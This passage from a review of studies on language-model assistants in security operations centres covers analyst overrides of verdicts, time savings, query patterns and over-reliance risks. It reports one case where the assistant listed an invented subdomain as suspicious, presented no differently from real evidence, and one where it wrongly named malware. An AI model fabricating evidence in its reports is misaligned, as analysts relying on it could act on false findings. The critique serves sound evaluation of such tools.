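Analysts lowered the assistant's verdict in 34 tickets and raised it in two. Many of the changes drew on local knowledge that the assistant lacked. Of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, 15 came from one rule that detects Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels to control machines, but students also use them for their own projects, and analysts knew that student use was far more common on this network.

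That is a sensible reason to dismiss most such alerts, but it would also lead an analyst to dismiss the rare one caused by an attacker. In all 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report. Anyone who reopened one of these tickets later would see a benign verdict but not what the assistant had been unable to establish. A SOC could avoid this by storing the assistant's original draft with the ticket.

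In the first row, which matters most for missed attacks, analysts overturned none of the 38 benign verdicts. They may have checked them all and found them correct, or they may have accepted some without much checking. It is impossible to tell which, because nobody independently investigated the tickets. Even if one benign verdict in 100 were wrong, there would be a 68% chance that all 38 were correct, so this sample gave analysts little opportunity to show that they could catch a missed attack.

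Banstola and colleagues take the changed verdicts as a sign that analysts did not trust the assistant too much. The changes are good evidence that analysts read the drafts and were willing to disagree with warnings, but they don't show whether analysts would disagree with an all-clear. The analysts in Bono's phishing trial did badly at that.

Analysts also kept the assistant's recommendation in 74 tickets, or 69%. But 38 of those had benign drafts, which recommended no action, so there was nothing to reject. In 34 of the other 70 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action. They usually kept the evidence in those 34, and the median reuse score was still 94.2%. In two of them, analysts agreed that the activity was malicious, but the account had already been disabled or the traffic blocked.

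### The seven conflicts and the invented subdomain

In seven tickets, the assistant's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The median reuse score for these was 67.9%, compared with 97.4% for the 72 tickets where the verdicts matched. Analysts who disagreed this strongly usually rewrote much of the report.

Banstola and colleagues consider only one of the seven a clear error by the assistant. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless public service that tells a computer its internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses the same service, so the alert included a link to a VirusTotal page about one such program. The assistant took the link to mean that this program was on the machine. It looked up the malware's hash and named the malware in its report, even though it also reported finding no matching activity on the machine.

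A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine and shown real malware. Only a support check, in this case checking what connects the hash to the machine, could catch the mistake.

The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of these, the traffic came from large cloud providers and the firewall had already blocked it. The assistant called it malicious because of the pattern, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because nothing had got through.

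Part of this disagreement is about what "benign" means. A blocked attack is harmless to the university, but it is still an attack. A report with separate fields for whether the activity was an attack and whether it succeeded would let both sides record what they believed.

The most worrying failure, which did not involve a conflicting verdict, came in a ticket about a Cloudflare tunnel. The assistant listed a subdomain as suspicious. Its name fitted the pattern the alert described, but it appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. The analyst found this out by asking the assistant where the name had come from.

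Nothing in the draft distinguished the invented domain name from a real one. By contrast, when the assistant sent a network address to a tool that accepts only domain names, the tool returned a visible error. Ordinary code could have caught the invented name by checking whether each domain name in the draft appeared in the alert or the saved results. The assistant already stored all the data needed for this check.

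This was the only fabrication the researchers recorded in 108 tickets. They could compare the drafts with the raw results, but they don't describe checking every claim, so there may have been others. An analyst caught this one, but that doesn't show how many fabrications analysts would miss.

More often, the assistant failed to find information. In 12 tickets, its tools couldn't identify the device, the user or the contents of the traffic, and the analyst filled in the missing details by hand.

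### Whether easier checking explains the adoption

The researchers conclude that analysts adopted the assistant largely because screenshots made its reports easy to verify. They have some good reasons to think so, since they were working in the SOC and saw their colleagues' attitude shift. Analysts had also objected to the earlier text-only results, and one said they would need to see how the assistant reached its conclusions to trust it more.

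The increase in reuse is weak evidence that the screenshots helped. Median reuse rose from 50.0% before the screenshots to 96.7% after, but only three tickets came before. Banstola and colleagues say this comparison is only descriptive. There was no control group, and during the same months analysts gained experience with the assistant, wrote their own instructions and received a new default layout, after which use increased further. Some analysts also left or joined, and shifts varied from week to week.

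Another, simpler explanation for the effect of the screenshots is that the assistant saved analysts work by supplying them, whether or not anyone looked at them closely. Analysts at this SOC always attached screenshots to their reports, and reviewers expected them, so an analyst with a text-only draft still had to visit every page and capture the images. Analysts could have valued the screenshots as proof, as finished paperwork, or as both.

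High reuse doesn't show whether analysts checked the assistant's work, because they could file the same report either way. Analysts added at least one image of their own in 51 tickets, which suggests that they often looked something up themselves. They sent the assistant a follow-up message in only 17 tickets.

The analysts' choice of tickets could also have raised the reuse scores. Use was voluntary, so they may have kept unusual tickets for themselves and given the assistant the routine ones. The researchers gave access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, so that mistakes would be less likely to go unnoticed. The assistant had no official approval, and Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that people may become less careful once management endorses such a tool.

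A study could test the researchers' explanation by planting errors in drafts with and without screenshots. The drafts without screenshots would need to come with the same images in a separate folder, so that both groups had the same material.

### How much time the assistant saved

The SOC had no record of when analysts started work on a ticket by hand, so the researchers asked them how long this work usually took. The table compares those estimates with the measured times for the three analysts who used the assistant most.

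| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with assistant | Estimated time by hand | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of ticket | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

Banstola and colleagues estimate from these figures a time saving of 30% to 50%. That is plausible for A2 and A3. For A5, only the analyst's own impression supports it, because the measured time was no shorter than the low end of the estimate for complex tickets and much longer than the estimate for routine ones.

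The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was. But people may overestimate how long tedious work takes, and the tickets they gave the assistant may have been easier than average.

In an earlier test, the two researchers timed themselves on eight tickets, handling each once by hand and once with the assistant, and reported an average saving of about 40%. The saving depended on the order. The assistant cut the total time by 56% on the four tickets they had already done by hand, but by only 4% on the four where they used it first. First attempts averaged 10 minutes with the assistant and 16 without, a saving of 37%. Each of these averages covers only four tickets, but comparing first attempts avoids the advantage of already knowing the answer.

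None of these timings separates the assistant's running time from the time analysts spent checking its draft. An analyst who closed a ticket in seven minutes may have found the evidence quick to check or may not have checked it at all.

A2 thought the benefit went beyond speed, because the assistant took over the dull steps and left more time for analysis. By the last two weeks, A2 reported, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the assistant).

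### What analysts ask for

The university's assistant gave a verdict on every ticket, whether or not the analyst wanted one. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined what analysts asked for when they could ask anything. The study covered 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024.

About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% were requests for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer evidence they can use to decide for themselves, and recommend that investigation tools show evidence by default and leave out the verdict.

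The 4% is weaker support for this than it looks. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. It often would have lacked the facts for a verdict, so analysts had little reason to ask for one. They may also have received verdicts without asking, because GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps when it explained commands.

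Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. The most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users, but all 45 worked at the same company. The study didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or led to better decisions. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, plans a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

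In both studies, analysts found a model useful for collecting and explaining evidence. At the university, they used at least some of the draft's text in 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. However, they accepted every benign verdict, so a general preference for evidence may not stop people from relying on a verdict a tool gives them.

### What practitioners say about the risk

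Many practitioners worry about this kind of reliance. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 892 Reddit posts, found that people mostly described language models as decision support and rarely gave them full control. Doubts about reliability and the work of verifying answers were among the main reasons. Nath and colleagues couldn't confirm that the posters worked in security.

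*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. They rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks they were given, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few admitted they didn't always verify a model's output.

Many participants wanted reasoning and sources so that they could check an answer, but others doubted that these would protect them. One warned that citations aren't always reliable, and another that a model can give persuasive reasoning for a wrong answer. Participants also often recommended safeguards they hadn't used. Retrieval came up in almost every interview as a way to base answers on real data, but only one participant had used it.

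The interviews record opinions and don't measure how often anyone accepted a wrong answer, but they describe how careful checking might fade over a longer period than the university study covered. One SOC manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip another, until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.
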